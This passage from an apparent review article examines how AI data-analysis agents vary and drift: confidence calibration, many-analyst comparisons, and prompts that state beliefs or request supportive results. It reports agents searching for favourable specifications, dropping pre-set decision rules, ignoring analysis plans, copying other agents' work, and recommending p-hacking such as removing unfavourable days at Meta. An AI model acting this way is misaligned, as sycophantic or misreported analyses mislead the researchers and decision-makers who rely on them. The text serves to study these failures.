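The Overlap check would catch some of this behaviour, because an agent that answers from memory should give similar scores to real and shuffled data. GPT-5.2-Codex gave them different scores on the datasets that passed. Its average on the football question, which is well known among statisticians, fell from 64 to 23 after shuffling. However, shuffling tests only whether an agent notices that a relationship has gone, not whether it would accept data that point the other way.

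### The agent's stated confidence

Asking the agent how stable its answer is would take much less computing than running it 200 times. Rewolinski and colleagues tried this by having a second GPT-5.2-Codex agent read each finished analysis and its code, then estimate how many of 100 repeat analyses, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive score. They compared this estimate with the share of the other runs that actually scored higher.

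The rank correlation between the two was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Most of the reviewing agent's estimates fell between 30 and 70, even when a score was extreme. The task was hard because the reviewer saw only one analysis and had to guess how it ranked among others. The low correlation does not show that agents are equally poor at judging whether a conclusion is right, but Liu's measurements suggest a problem there too, because the stated odds moved much further than the observed odds of success.

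Evidence from related tasks is mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that reviewed finished programming tasks estimated an average chance of success of 61% to 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the tasks had succeeded. Telling the agents to look for faults reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less overconfident because it gave them definite feedback. That feedback helps a data-analysis agent less, because a badly chosen regression can still run without an error.

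Calibration also differs between newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about documents. When GPT-5.6 Sol gave an answer with at least 90% confidence, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the simpler version of the test and mildly overconfident in the harder one. The test did not involve statistical analysis.

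Asking a model the same question repeatedly can be a better guide to whether its answer will change when the table is rewritten than asking how confident it is. In the row-classification tests by Zhang, Ye and Zha, Qwen3.8-27B changed its answer under at least one rewrite in 23% of the cases where its stated confidence was highest. The researchers also asked the model each question ten times and measured confidence by how many answers agreed with the original one. Among the cases that ranked highest on that measure, only 2.6% changed. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. In row classification and a second task, spotting anomalies, 17% to 23% of the decision models' answers were wrong under every rewrite, and these errors can't be detected by measuring instability.

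Asking an agent specifically whether the data support its answer may also help. Zhang and Li asked each agent this. After they reversed the evidence, agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs that followed the new data, compared with 13% of the runs that kept the old answer. In most of the runs that ignored the new data, the agent therefore reported that the support was incomplete, although its final answer did not indicate this.

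## Repeated runs on the same data

An agent can reach different conclusions when it runs more than once on the same input. Human analysts also disagree about the same data, which gives a baseline for judging agents. In a *many-analyst study*, independent analysts receive the same data and question, and the organisers compare their answers. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found significant evidence of bias. Estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 11% lower than for light-skinned players to nearly three times as high.

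In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams disagreed even on the sign of the effect. The organisers recorded the decisions each team made in its analysis, but these decisions explained less than 10% of the variation in the results.

Both questions may be unusually contentious. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, instead drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. In 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst confirmed the claim. Analysts who rated their expertise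 higher did not get results closer to the original ones. The analysts had seen the original study, which may have led some of them to choose similar methods.

### Five sets of instructions and an auditor

Bertran and colleagues ran a similar experiment with agents, using the football data and two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of whether AI tools lengthen programming tasks. The other combined American election surveys from 1948 to 2020, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news have a closer link between their ideology and their policy positions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all now well behind the best available.

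The researchers fixed the estimand for each question, so that agents would not disagree merely because they measured different things. For the football question, the estimand was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, after adjustment. Each agent still chose how to clean the data, which controls to include, which model to fit and how to calculate the standard errors. It then stated whether the data supported the hypothesis.

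The agents worked under five sets of instructions, which Bertran and colleagues call personas. The first was neutral, the second added that the hypothesis was probably false, and the third added that it was true and that the analysis was the last piece of evidence needed for a paper. In the fourth, the researchers told the agent to search exhaustively for specifications that supported the hypothesis, skip corrections for multiple testing and present the most supportive result it could defend as its main finding. The fifth was the same, except that the agent had to keep this aim out of its report and achieve it by any means.

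A separate agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited all 4,946 runs. It read the full transcripts, including code and intermediate output, and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong estimand or no proper measure of uncertainty. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. Rejection rates were 21% to 23% for the first three personas, but 53% and 57% for the two that searched for support. They also differed by model, from 18% for Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder.

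Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The agents had used different numbers of controls, different types of regression and standard errors, and different ways of combining the survey years. The other two datasets showed similar patterns.

Runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the television question and 66 in the programming trial. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. The large gap in the programming trial shows that random assignment does not by itself prevent an agent from searching for an analysis that supports the hypothesis. He et al. found only a modest increase in false positives in randomised experiments, but their agents could choose only the adjustment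 variables.

Most of the gap came from the instruction to search. The sceptical and enthusiastic personas differed only modestly, so the 34 to 66 points measure how far a determined user can push an agent, not the effect of mentioning a hunch. The audit's reliability also depends on the auditor, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to evaluate one. In under 1% of analyses, the agent's verdict contradicted the direction of its own estimate. The auditor did not consistently catch these contradictions, and the researchers corrected the verdicts with a script.

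### 150 agents measure the same market

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, used newer models and did not steer them towards any result. They gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. Each agent worked in isolation and estimated the yearly change in six features of the market, choosing its own measures where the instructions left them open.

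The table gives the median estimate for each feature and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates). The last column gives the single choice that best predicted an agent's estimate and the share of the variation in estimates it explained.

| Feature | Median change per year | Interquartile range, in points | Most important choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | -0.1% | 2.4 | How to measure efficiency (17%) |
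| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | -6.2% | 0.4 | Original values or logarithms (88%) |
| Realised spread (traders' profit from that gap) | 4.8% | 5.3 | How to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.8% | 10.7 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility within the day | 3.1% | 0.5 | Original values or logarithms (21%) |
| Price impact of trades | -10.3% | 10.3 | How to measure impact (62%) |

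The agents agreed closely when the instructions defined the measure precisely. All 150 correctly found that the quoted spread had fallen. In the raw data, it fell from about 0.49 to 0.28 hundredths of a percent of the price.

The agents disagreed about trading volume largely because they interpreted the question differently. Ninety measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both results can be right because the fund's price rose. If the price rises by about 11% a year, a 4.6% annual fall in the number of shares traded becomes a 6% rise in dollar volume. Among agents that used the same measure, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 percentage points.

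A less visible choice reversed the sign of the result for market efficiency. Many agents measured efficiency by the correlation between one return and the next, which should be zero if past prices do not help to predict future ones. Some tracked the correlation itself and others tracked its absolute value. If the correlation moves from -0.05 to -0.10, the first measure falls and the second rises. The median estimates were -0.6% a year for the correlation itself and +1.6% for its absolute value. A user would need to read the code or the formula to notice the difference.

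In a follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao reported that the interquartile range of estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times the typical agent's standard error. For four of the six features, it was more than three times the standard error. An equally defensible choice can therefore give an estimate far outside an agent's confidence interval.

The choices also depended on the model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used correlations between returns, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares the variability of returns over longer and shorter periods. The follow-up repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents running GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The interquartile range for volume was 1.7 points among the Codex agents, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents. A user who ran only Codex would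 hardly have noticed that the question was ambiguous.

### What feedback and examples changed

Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews of its report from two other agents, one running Sonnet and one running Opus. The agents revised their work extensively, and 42% changed at least one measure, but the interquartile ranges barely changed. Each agent received different criticism, and about as many moved away from the median as towards it. Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on a human study in which 164 finance teams analysed the same futures data. Disagreement among those teams fell by 47% over four stages of feedback. The comparison is rough because the human teams had mostly different questions and an extra stage.

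In the last stage, every agent saw the five reports that the reviewing agents had rated highest. This had a much larger effect, cutting the interquartile range by 98% for the quoted spread and by 80% for price impact. Four of the five reports measured price impact from individual trades, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used another measure switched to that one.

The agents seem to have copied the reports without judging whether this improved their analysis. Of the five reports, two measured trading volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had measured shares switched to dollars. Although 91% of the agents changed their measure, the interquartile range stayed the same. Disagreement about market efficiency more than doubled, because many agents adopted the variance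 ratio from the reports but calculated it in different ways.

Deferring to highly rated work can be reasonable, and a human analyst might do the same. But agents chose the top reports, so the agreement partly reflects the reviewing agents' preferences. Runs provide separate evidence only if the agents cannot see each other's work. In trial runs without isolation, Gao and Xiao found that agents located and copied other agents' output. The same could happen when a user starts several runs in the same folder.

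### Variation under identical settings

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often they pick a less likely one. Setting it to zero should in principle make the output repeatable. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested whether it does for data analysis. They had six models write code to analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, using two prompt styles and four temperatures. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

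Results differed between identical runs even at a temperature of zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace mostly to data preparation. For example, the code had to sort the records by date to identify reappointments, and how it ordered records with the same date determined which one counted as the first appointment. Programs also differed in whether they dropped records with no department name, which changed the sample for the final regression.

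Most of these differences did not change the conclusion. The regression slope varied in sign and size, but in nearly all attempts, as in a human analyst's analysis, it was not significantly different from zero. Only a few attempts produced a result that someone might report as significant. The models wrote their code without seeing the results or revising it. An agent that can inspect its output might correct some of these choices or introduce new ones.

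This variation lets a user obtain a preferred answer without asking for it. Suppose 20% of an agent's runs on a dataset support a hypothesis. With the data fixed, separate runs are independent, so the chance that at least one of ten supports it is 1 - 0.8^10, or 89%. A user who starts ten runs and keeps the result they prefer has carried out a specification search, even if no agent searched within its own run. In Gao and Xiao's first stage, a typical run cost about $3 and took just under an hour.

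### Small decisions and undisclosed ones

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) studied which decisions matter, using 204 of the football analyses that Bertran and colleagues had collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the code of 19 of the original human teams. Claude models read each program and report, listed the decisions, and grouped those that answered the same analytic question. They identified 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis, on 317 questions.

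The count of 317 is approximate, since repeating the final grouping on the same input gave between about 281 and 317. The common questions were much more stable. All 18 questions that came up in at least a quarter of the analyses reappeared when the researchers rebuilt the list from scratch.

A common question matters little if nearly everyone answers it the same way. Balaji and colleagues therefore calculated an effective number of answers, where p is the share of analyses that gave each answer:

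1 / (sum of p²)

The effective number is 2 when analysts split evenly between two answers and 1.2 when 90% of them choose the same one. Seventeen questions came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and had an effective number above 1.5.

The method of calculating standard errors was the choice most closely linked to the verdict, accounting for nearly a quarter of the variation in verdicts that the decisions could explain. The type of regression and the treatment of players without a skin-tone rating each accounted for about 8%. The same player appears in many rows of the football data, and ignoring this can turn an inconclusive result into a significant one, as with the repeated measurements in P-Bench.

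These figures do not prove that the choice of standard error caused the verdicts. The 204 runs include all five personas, and agents with the confirmation-seeking personas were instructed to prefer methods of calculating uncertainty that favoured the hypothesis. The choice of standard error may therefore partly reflect the agent's instructions. The decisions also explained only 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in effect sizes when Balaji and colleagues used them to predict runs they had held back.

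Between 7% and 9% of decisions, or one or two per analysis, appeared in the code but not in the report. This rate depends on which model does the reading, and it roughly doubled when Sonnet replaced Opus. From the reports alone, the researchers could reconstruct about 64% of the decisions in the agents' analyses and 53% of those in the human teams'. These shares are lower than one would expect if only 7% to 9% of decisions were missing, presumably because a report can mention a decision too vaguely for anyone to reconstruct it. By the share reconstructed, the agents disclosed more than the human teams did, but only 19 human teams had shared code that the researchers could use.

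Fuller instructions can remove much of the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team that had analysed the football data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's estimate. The decisions the team had left undocumented did not change its conclusion.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

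Close agreement between runs may only mean that the agents tend to make the same choices. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave GPT-5.2 the task that the 164 finance teams had completed. The model saw a description of the data, not the data themselves, and revised its code only when the code failed to run properly. Its estimates varied much less than the human teams' estimates, but differed systematically from them on the more complex questions. Many human teams removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of trading, but the model rarely did. The gap remained when the researchers compared the model with only the best human work.

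The human teams were not necessarily right. Many of them measured a trend by averaging relative changes, which can create a trend where there is none. If a quantity alternates between 100 and 50, its changes are -50% and +100%, which average to a gain of 25%. GPT-5.2 mostly fitted a straight line instead. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's study did the same with that study's data. Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from human practice and take no position on which side is correct.

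Researchers at University College London compared an AI agent's repeated runs with a reference analysis and found that separate runs could make the same mistakes. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published study of treatment for macular degeneration, an eye disease. They ran each task three times in each of three interfaces, Chat, Code and Cowork.

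In one task, the agent wrote its own plan for analysing how long eyes took to reach good vision. The reference analysis included 5,978 eyes, but all six Chat and Code runs included 5,794 because each wrongly excluded a boundary value (for example, by using "below 70" instead of "70 or below"). Someone without the reference would have found the six matching totals reassuring. The mistake did little harm here because the estimated median time was still about two years.

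A more serious error appeared when the researchers gave the agent a detailed plan and instructed it to leave the number of injections out of the main model. In the reference analysis, eyes whose starting vision was five letters better on the eye chart reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. Four of the eight completed runs put the figure at 22% to 26%, mainly because the agent had included the number of injections despite the plan. Three runs, one from each interface, gave almost exactly 26%, so a user who saw only those three would have seen them agree almost perfectly on a wrong figure.

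The reference analysis was also flawed because it treated two eyes of the same patient as unrelated, and the agents' original runs made the same mistake. The study covers one model and one dataset, so it shows that repeated runs can share an error but not how often they do.

### Spread and error

A simple equation shows what repeated runs can measure. Let θ be the true effect, b a bias that all the runs share, e the chance error in this particular sample, and c the difference made by one run's own choices. Each run then reports:

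estimate = θ + b + e + c

Only c varies between runs, so the spread of their results measures how much the result depends on analytic choices. More runs don't reduce b or e, so a confounded or chance finding can pass the Yes and Overlap checks.

Suppose the chance error in the data has a standard deviation of 2 and the agents' choices add variation with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 runs on the same data reduces the standard deviation from the agents' choices to 0.1 but leaves the one from chance error at 2. Someone who treated the runs as 100 independent studies would report a standard error of 0.1, about 20 times too small.

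For the same reason, the share of runs that find an effect is not an error rate. Of the 29 teams that analysed the football data, 20 (69%) found significant referee bias. All 20 gave a false positive if referees are not biased, but if referees are biased, the 20 were right to report an effect and the other nine missed it.

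## Experiments that vary what the user believes or asks for

Running an agent repeatedly shows how its choices affect the result only when those choices differ between runs. If the prompt biases every run in the same direction, a hundred runs can agree on the same slanted result. To measure this bias, researchers give agents the same data and question but change what the prompt says the user believes or asks for.

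*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To please a user, an agent can change which specifications it runs, which results it reports, or how favourably it describes the same result. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) separates factual from tonal sycophancy in statistical analysis. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's intelligence, the ability to choose and apply suitable methods, from integrity, the ability to resist pressure towards a preferred answer. It tests integrity by adding cues about the desired result and checking whether a model's conclusions change. P-Bench tests only intelligence, so a perfect score would not show that an agent can resist this pressure.

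### Opposing beliefs about the same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs on four questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For immigration and coffee, half the agents received a favourable view and half an unfavourable one. For the other two, half believed in an effect and half doubted it. Every prompt told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

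Each agent ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with access to the results of all earlier rounds. At the end it chose one of the 100 specifications as its main finding. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, or 160 in all. An agent running GPT-5.4 then reviewed the analyses for major methodological errors, and the published comparisons use the 137 that passed.

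On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with human researchers. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the earlier study with 73 teams and found that researchers who favoured immigration tended to report that it raises support for welfare, while those who opposed it tended to report that it lowers support. Among the 42 teams with a clear stance, the two sides' average estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points in the same direction, which is 72% of the human gap.

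The 72% is a rough estimate. If the p-value of 0.00018 for the agents' gap comes from an ordinary test of the difference, the standard error is about 0.5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 3 points, or from a third of the human gap to slightly more than all of it. The agents provide better evidence than the human teams in one respect, because they differed only in their prompts, whereas researchers with opposing views may also differ in training or experience.

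The gap in statistical significance was about nine times as large for agents as for humans. Measured in standard errors from zero, the two sides' estimates differed by 5.7 on average for agents and 0.6 for humans. On the other three questions, as on immigration, each group's estimates leaned towards its assigned belief. For immigration, the gap also appeared with GPT-5.4 in Codex. It persisted when Miao, Pritchard and Zou required every agent to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the immigrant share on a combined welfare score. Different interpretations of the question therefore do not fully explain the agents' disagreement. Gao and Xiao's agents did disagree for that reason when some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares.

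The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any link with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still disagreed in the expected direction, by 0.8 points. Both groups analysed the same shuffled file, so the gap must come from what they chose to run and report. The gap measures how far apart the estimates were, not how many were significant, so it is not a false-positive rate.

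The gap shrank by 60% on shuffled data, so much of its size on the real data depended on patterns in those data. Miao, Pritchard and Zou instead take the result as a sign that the divergence comes from analytic choices and not from a signal in the data. But countries with many immigrants differ from others in wealth and history, and specifications that adjust for this in different ways give systematically different results. Shuffling removes most of these systematic differences between specifications, leaving the agents mainly chance patterns to choose from.

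### How the gap grew from round to round

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs produced almost the same average estimates on all four questions. The gap between their estimates then widened steadily up to the tenth round, as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when each agent picked its main finding. The researchers attributed the first increase to exploration and the second to selection, and found that both contributed substantially on every question.

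Choosing which estimate to report can alone create a large gap between agents' results. Suppose two agents run the same 100 specifications, and the estimates follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one agent reports a randomly chosen positive estimate and the other a randomly chosen negative one, their reports will differ by about 1.6 points on average.

The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration contributed. The dataset included both the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) and the flow (net arrivals over a period). Specifications that used the stock mostly gave negative estimates, and those that used the flow were much more likely to give positive ones. The odds that a specification used the flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across all the analytic options, the more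 strongly an option favoured positive estimates, the more pro-immigration agents tended to use it relative to anti-immigration agents (rank correlation 0.72).

Two agents with opposing beliefs ran simple regressions on data from all countries together and got essentially the same small negative estimates, but responded to them differently in their notes. The anti-immigration agent wrote that the models "show consistently negative" effects. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to add *fixed effects*, terms that control for stable differences between countries.

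The pro-immigration agent's decision to add country fixed effects is good practice, and a reviewer would probably have recommended it. Across all the agents' specifications, adding them made a positive estimate less likely, so it was not an obvious way to get one. The bias arose because the agent with the unwelcome result looked for a confounder, while the agent with the welcome result accepted its estimate. Each step is defensible by itself, so it is unsurprising that most of the finished analyses passed review by human experts and by an AI agent.

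### Estimates and verdicts under three prompts

A second experiment on the same immigration question found almost no effect of a stated belief. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, an earlier version of *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* In each run, the agent had to write a plan before analysing any data, follow it as written, and classify the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy as supported, not supported or not testable.

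The researchers ran each agent 20 times under each of three prompts. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The third asked the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs ended in a verdict of support.

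| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Request for supportive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the stated belief, the average estimate of both agents moved from -0.008 to -0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the hypothesis. The small rises in supportive verdicts could easily be due to chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out an effect. For Claude Code, the 95% interval for the change in the share of supportive verdicts runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 38.

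The stated belief may have had little effect on the agents' methods, although Alizadeh and colleagues argue that it reorganised them without changing the results. Claude Code included Italy 37 percentage points more often, and Codex used fixed effects for country and year 28 points more often. But the researchers compared 193 decisions, and none of these shifts was statistically detectable by itself. With 20 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two percentages can be as high as 16 points, so the largest of 193 differences could easily reach 40 points by chance. The shifts in the two agents were also uncorrelated (r = -0.03).

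The request for supportive results had a very different effect on Claude Code. The share of its verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Checking only the estimates would therefore have missed most of the request's effect.

Agents could reach opposite verdicts from the same estimates because each run produced so many. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted about 53 specifications per run. Typically, about ten estimates were significantly negative, two were significantly positive, and the rest were compatible with zero. An agent can summarise this as a mostly null result or as evidence that leans towards the hypothesis. Human analysts have the same freedom. Among the 73 human teams, the share of test results that supported the hypothesis explained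 only about a third of the variation in the teams' stated conclusions.

### What a missing decision rule explains

Deciding in advance how the estimates will determine the verdict can limit this freedom. The data covered attitudes to six kinds of policy, such as jobs, health care and housing. Under one possible rule, the hypothesis has support only if at least four of the six effects are negative and significant. If only two are, the verdict is "lack of support". An agent without a rule can point to those two effects and conclude "support", without changing any number.

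Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule. When the researchers asked for supportive results, 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in a favourable verdict. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code reached its favourable verdicts mainly by omitting rules and only occasionally by weakening them.

The researchers' own counts show that omitting a rule from the plan cannot fully explain the supportive conclusions. When they asked for supportive results, 18 runs ended in support but only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A rule in the plan therefore gave little protection against a request for supportive results. The number of plans with a rule fell only from 11 to 8, but the number of conclusions that quoted a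 rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. The remaining rules were also easier to satisfy, since only 2 plans required a minimum number of significant effects, down from 6.

In three runs, the agent openly loosened its standard. In one, it introduced a new rule after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 main effects pointed in the expected direction. The 18 effects came from overlapping survey data and related immigration measures, so a single chance pattern could push most of them the same way. The count would be much stronger evidence if the effects were independent, since 18 fair coins would produce at least 16 heads only about once in 1,500 attempts. In another run, the agent acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary, then used the looser one, although the main test in its plan was not significant.

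Codex shows that an agent can resist a request for supportive results without an explicit decision rule. None of its neutral plans contained a rule section and only 3 did after the request, yet 15 of the 20 runs still did not end in support for the hypothesis. However, the number of runs with a rule that accepted a significant effect of either the stock or the flow rose from 1 to 5, and such a rule gave the hypothesis two chances to pass. No Codex run relaxed the significance threshold.

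The experiment does not show why the two agents behaved so differently. The request for supportive results conflicted with the protocol, which told the agents not to tune their results. Claude Code may have given priority to the request and Codex to the protocol. The experiment tested only one version of each model, so the difference could also disappear in the next release.

When Codex was asked for a negative effect, the share of its estimates that were significantly positive fell from 16% to 5%. A fall is what we would expect if the request had steered its specifications, though the confidence intervals overlap, so it may be chance. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the fall means the request did not steer Codex's specifications at all, but it is not evidence of that.

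### Why stated beliefs mattered in one experiment

The two experiments used the same survey programme and nearly the same question, but they disagreed about the effect of stated beliefs, partly because they measured different things. Miao, Pritchard and Zou compared the single result that each agent chose from 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run. Averaging removes the effect of selection but not the effect of exploration, and in the first experiment the gap had already grown by the tenth round, before any agent selected its main finding.

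The timing of the agents' decisions probably explains more. In the experiment that found little effect, agents had to write their plans before seeing any results. The closest equivalent in the other experiment is the first round, before agents had seen any results, and the gap there was close to zero. On this reading, the two experiments agree that a belief has little effect on the analysis an agent would choose in advance. It would start to matter when the agent can see which choices favour the belief. Similarly, in randomised experiments by He and colleagues, the false-positive rate was higher when models revised their analyses after seeing results than when they reported their first proposals.

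The prompts also differed in strength. Miao, Pritchard and Zou told the agent to approach the analysis from its assigned perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible, and they reminded it of that perspective at the start of each of the ten rounds. The paper describes this as only stating a belief, but repeated reminders may encourage an agent to act on the belief. The other experiment stated the belief once. Its protocol also mentioned an earlier null finding and explained that the organisers would observe how analytic choices affect results, which may have made the agents more careful.

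The experiments also differed in what they compared. One compared estimates made under two opposing beliefs, and the other compared estimates made under one belief with those from a neutral prompt. If each belief shifts estimates equally far from the neutral result, the second difference is half the first, and 20 runs are less likely to detect it. One experiment also used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while the other used the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Newer models may be less suggestible, but no experiment has tested both generations with both procedures.

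Both experiments assigned the belief to the agent itself, which probably influences it more than a user mentioning an opinion in passing. Neither tested that second situation, which is the most common. Rewolinski and colleagues came closer to it with their leading statements, which had little effect, whereas Liu's sentence citing earlier research changed many verdicts. In the personas that Bertran and colleagues used, the instruction to search also had a far larger effect than the stated belief.

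### Requests for a significant result

A user can also ask directly for a significant result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which agents analysed data from four published papers with null results. According to the summary by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, the estimates moved only modestly under ordinary requests, including ones that suggested a direction. The agents refused openly improper requests, but their refusals were not robust, and some prompts led them to inflate their estimates.

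Published null results are a useful test because an agent that tries many analyses could find a significant effect where the original analysis did not, and anyone can compare the two estimates. Unlike null data, which contain no real effect, the data behind a published null result may contain one that the original analysis missed, perhaps because the sample was too small. A significant estimate from an agent is therefore suspicious but not necessarily false.

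*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* also found that pressure affects models' decisions about research. Its benchmark, IntegrityBench, has 36 paired tasks on recognising misconduct, choosing an ethical action, and making decisions from research materials. The results cover 18 versions of leading models under five levels of pressure. At the highest level, the models failed about one in three of the decisions where integrity was at stake. Neither larger size nor better reasoning reliably helped, which suggests that more capable models will not necessarily resist pressure better. Most of the tasks go beyond statistical analysis, so the failure rate does not estimate how often an agent would p-hack.

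### Confirmatory prompts in reproduction tasks

Pressure to confirm a result can also affect an agent that is only checking someone else's work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents the data and materials of 54 social science papers, divided into 221 tasks. In some tasks, an agent could fully reproduce the results from the materials. In others, missing data made the results impossible to reproduce, and the right response was to say so. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93% to 94% of the tasks right in each of three rounds of testing, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 58% to 65%.

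The researchers also tried a confirmatory prompt, which encourages the agent to confirm the published finding. Codex's accuracy on the reproducible tasks rose from 62% to 74%, but the share of non-reproducible tasks it correctly identified fell from 90% to 60%. These figures come from *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for Codex users that summarises the study.

A lower standard of evidence would produce the same pattern, because it makes an agent more likely to report a successful reproduction whether or not one is possible. Errors on the non-reproducible tasks are more serious than ordinary mistakes, because the supplied files lacked the data needed for the result and no analysis of them could have justified it.

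The confirmatory prompt raises overall accuracy only when more than about 71% of the tasks are reproducible, because it raises accuracy by 12 percentage points on those tasks and lowers it by 30 on the others. If 90% of the tasks are reproducible, overall accuracy rises from 65% to 73%. A benchmark that reports only this total would show an improvement, even though the agent misses four times as many of the results that it should have flagged.

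## What has been observed in companies and in AI-written papers

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the data and wrote the prompts. Records from companies and from AI-written papers show whether similar failures occur when agents do ordinary work. These records rarely give an error rate, because nobody knows which effects are real or how many analyses went unreported.

### A data-analysis agent at Meta

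Companies often use an *A/B test* to help decide whether to launch a change to an app. They show the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Meta to help staff with these tests. Staff chat with the agent or schedule a prompt, such as a request for a report every morning. Fetching results accounts for 45% of its use and diagnostic checks for 20%. Staff still decide whether to launch a change.

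The language model in this agent chooses which procedures to run, and fixed code calculates every number in its reports. This guards against invented figures but does not prevent specification search. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some users asked for this kind of help, and their prompts occasionally worked. One asked whether the result was "stat-sig" in any seven-day period. Another said that the result could become significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it.

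Removing one day of data can change a test's conclusion. Suppose the new version does better in a 14-day test, with a p-value of 0.09, and every day is equally noisy. Dropping the new version's worst day typically lowers the p-value to about 0.035. If the two versions are equally good, the option to drop that day raises a user's chance of finding a significant improvement from 2.5% to about 6%.

Some exclusions are legitimate. In another session, the agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric counted some events twice on days when versions of the experiment rotated. A fault like that justifies correcting or removing every affected day, including the favourable ones. A reason that the agent finds only after the user has named an unwelcome date is much weaker, because an agent that looks hard enough will find something odd about almost any day.

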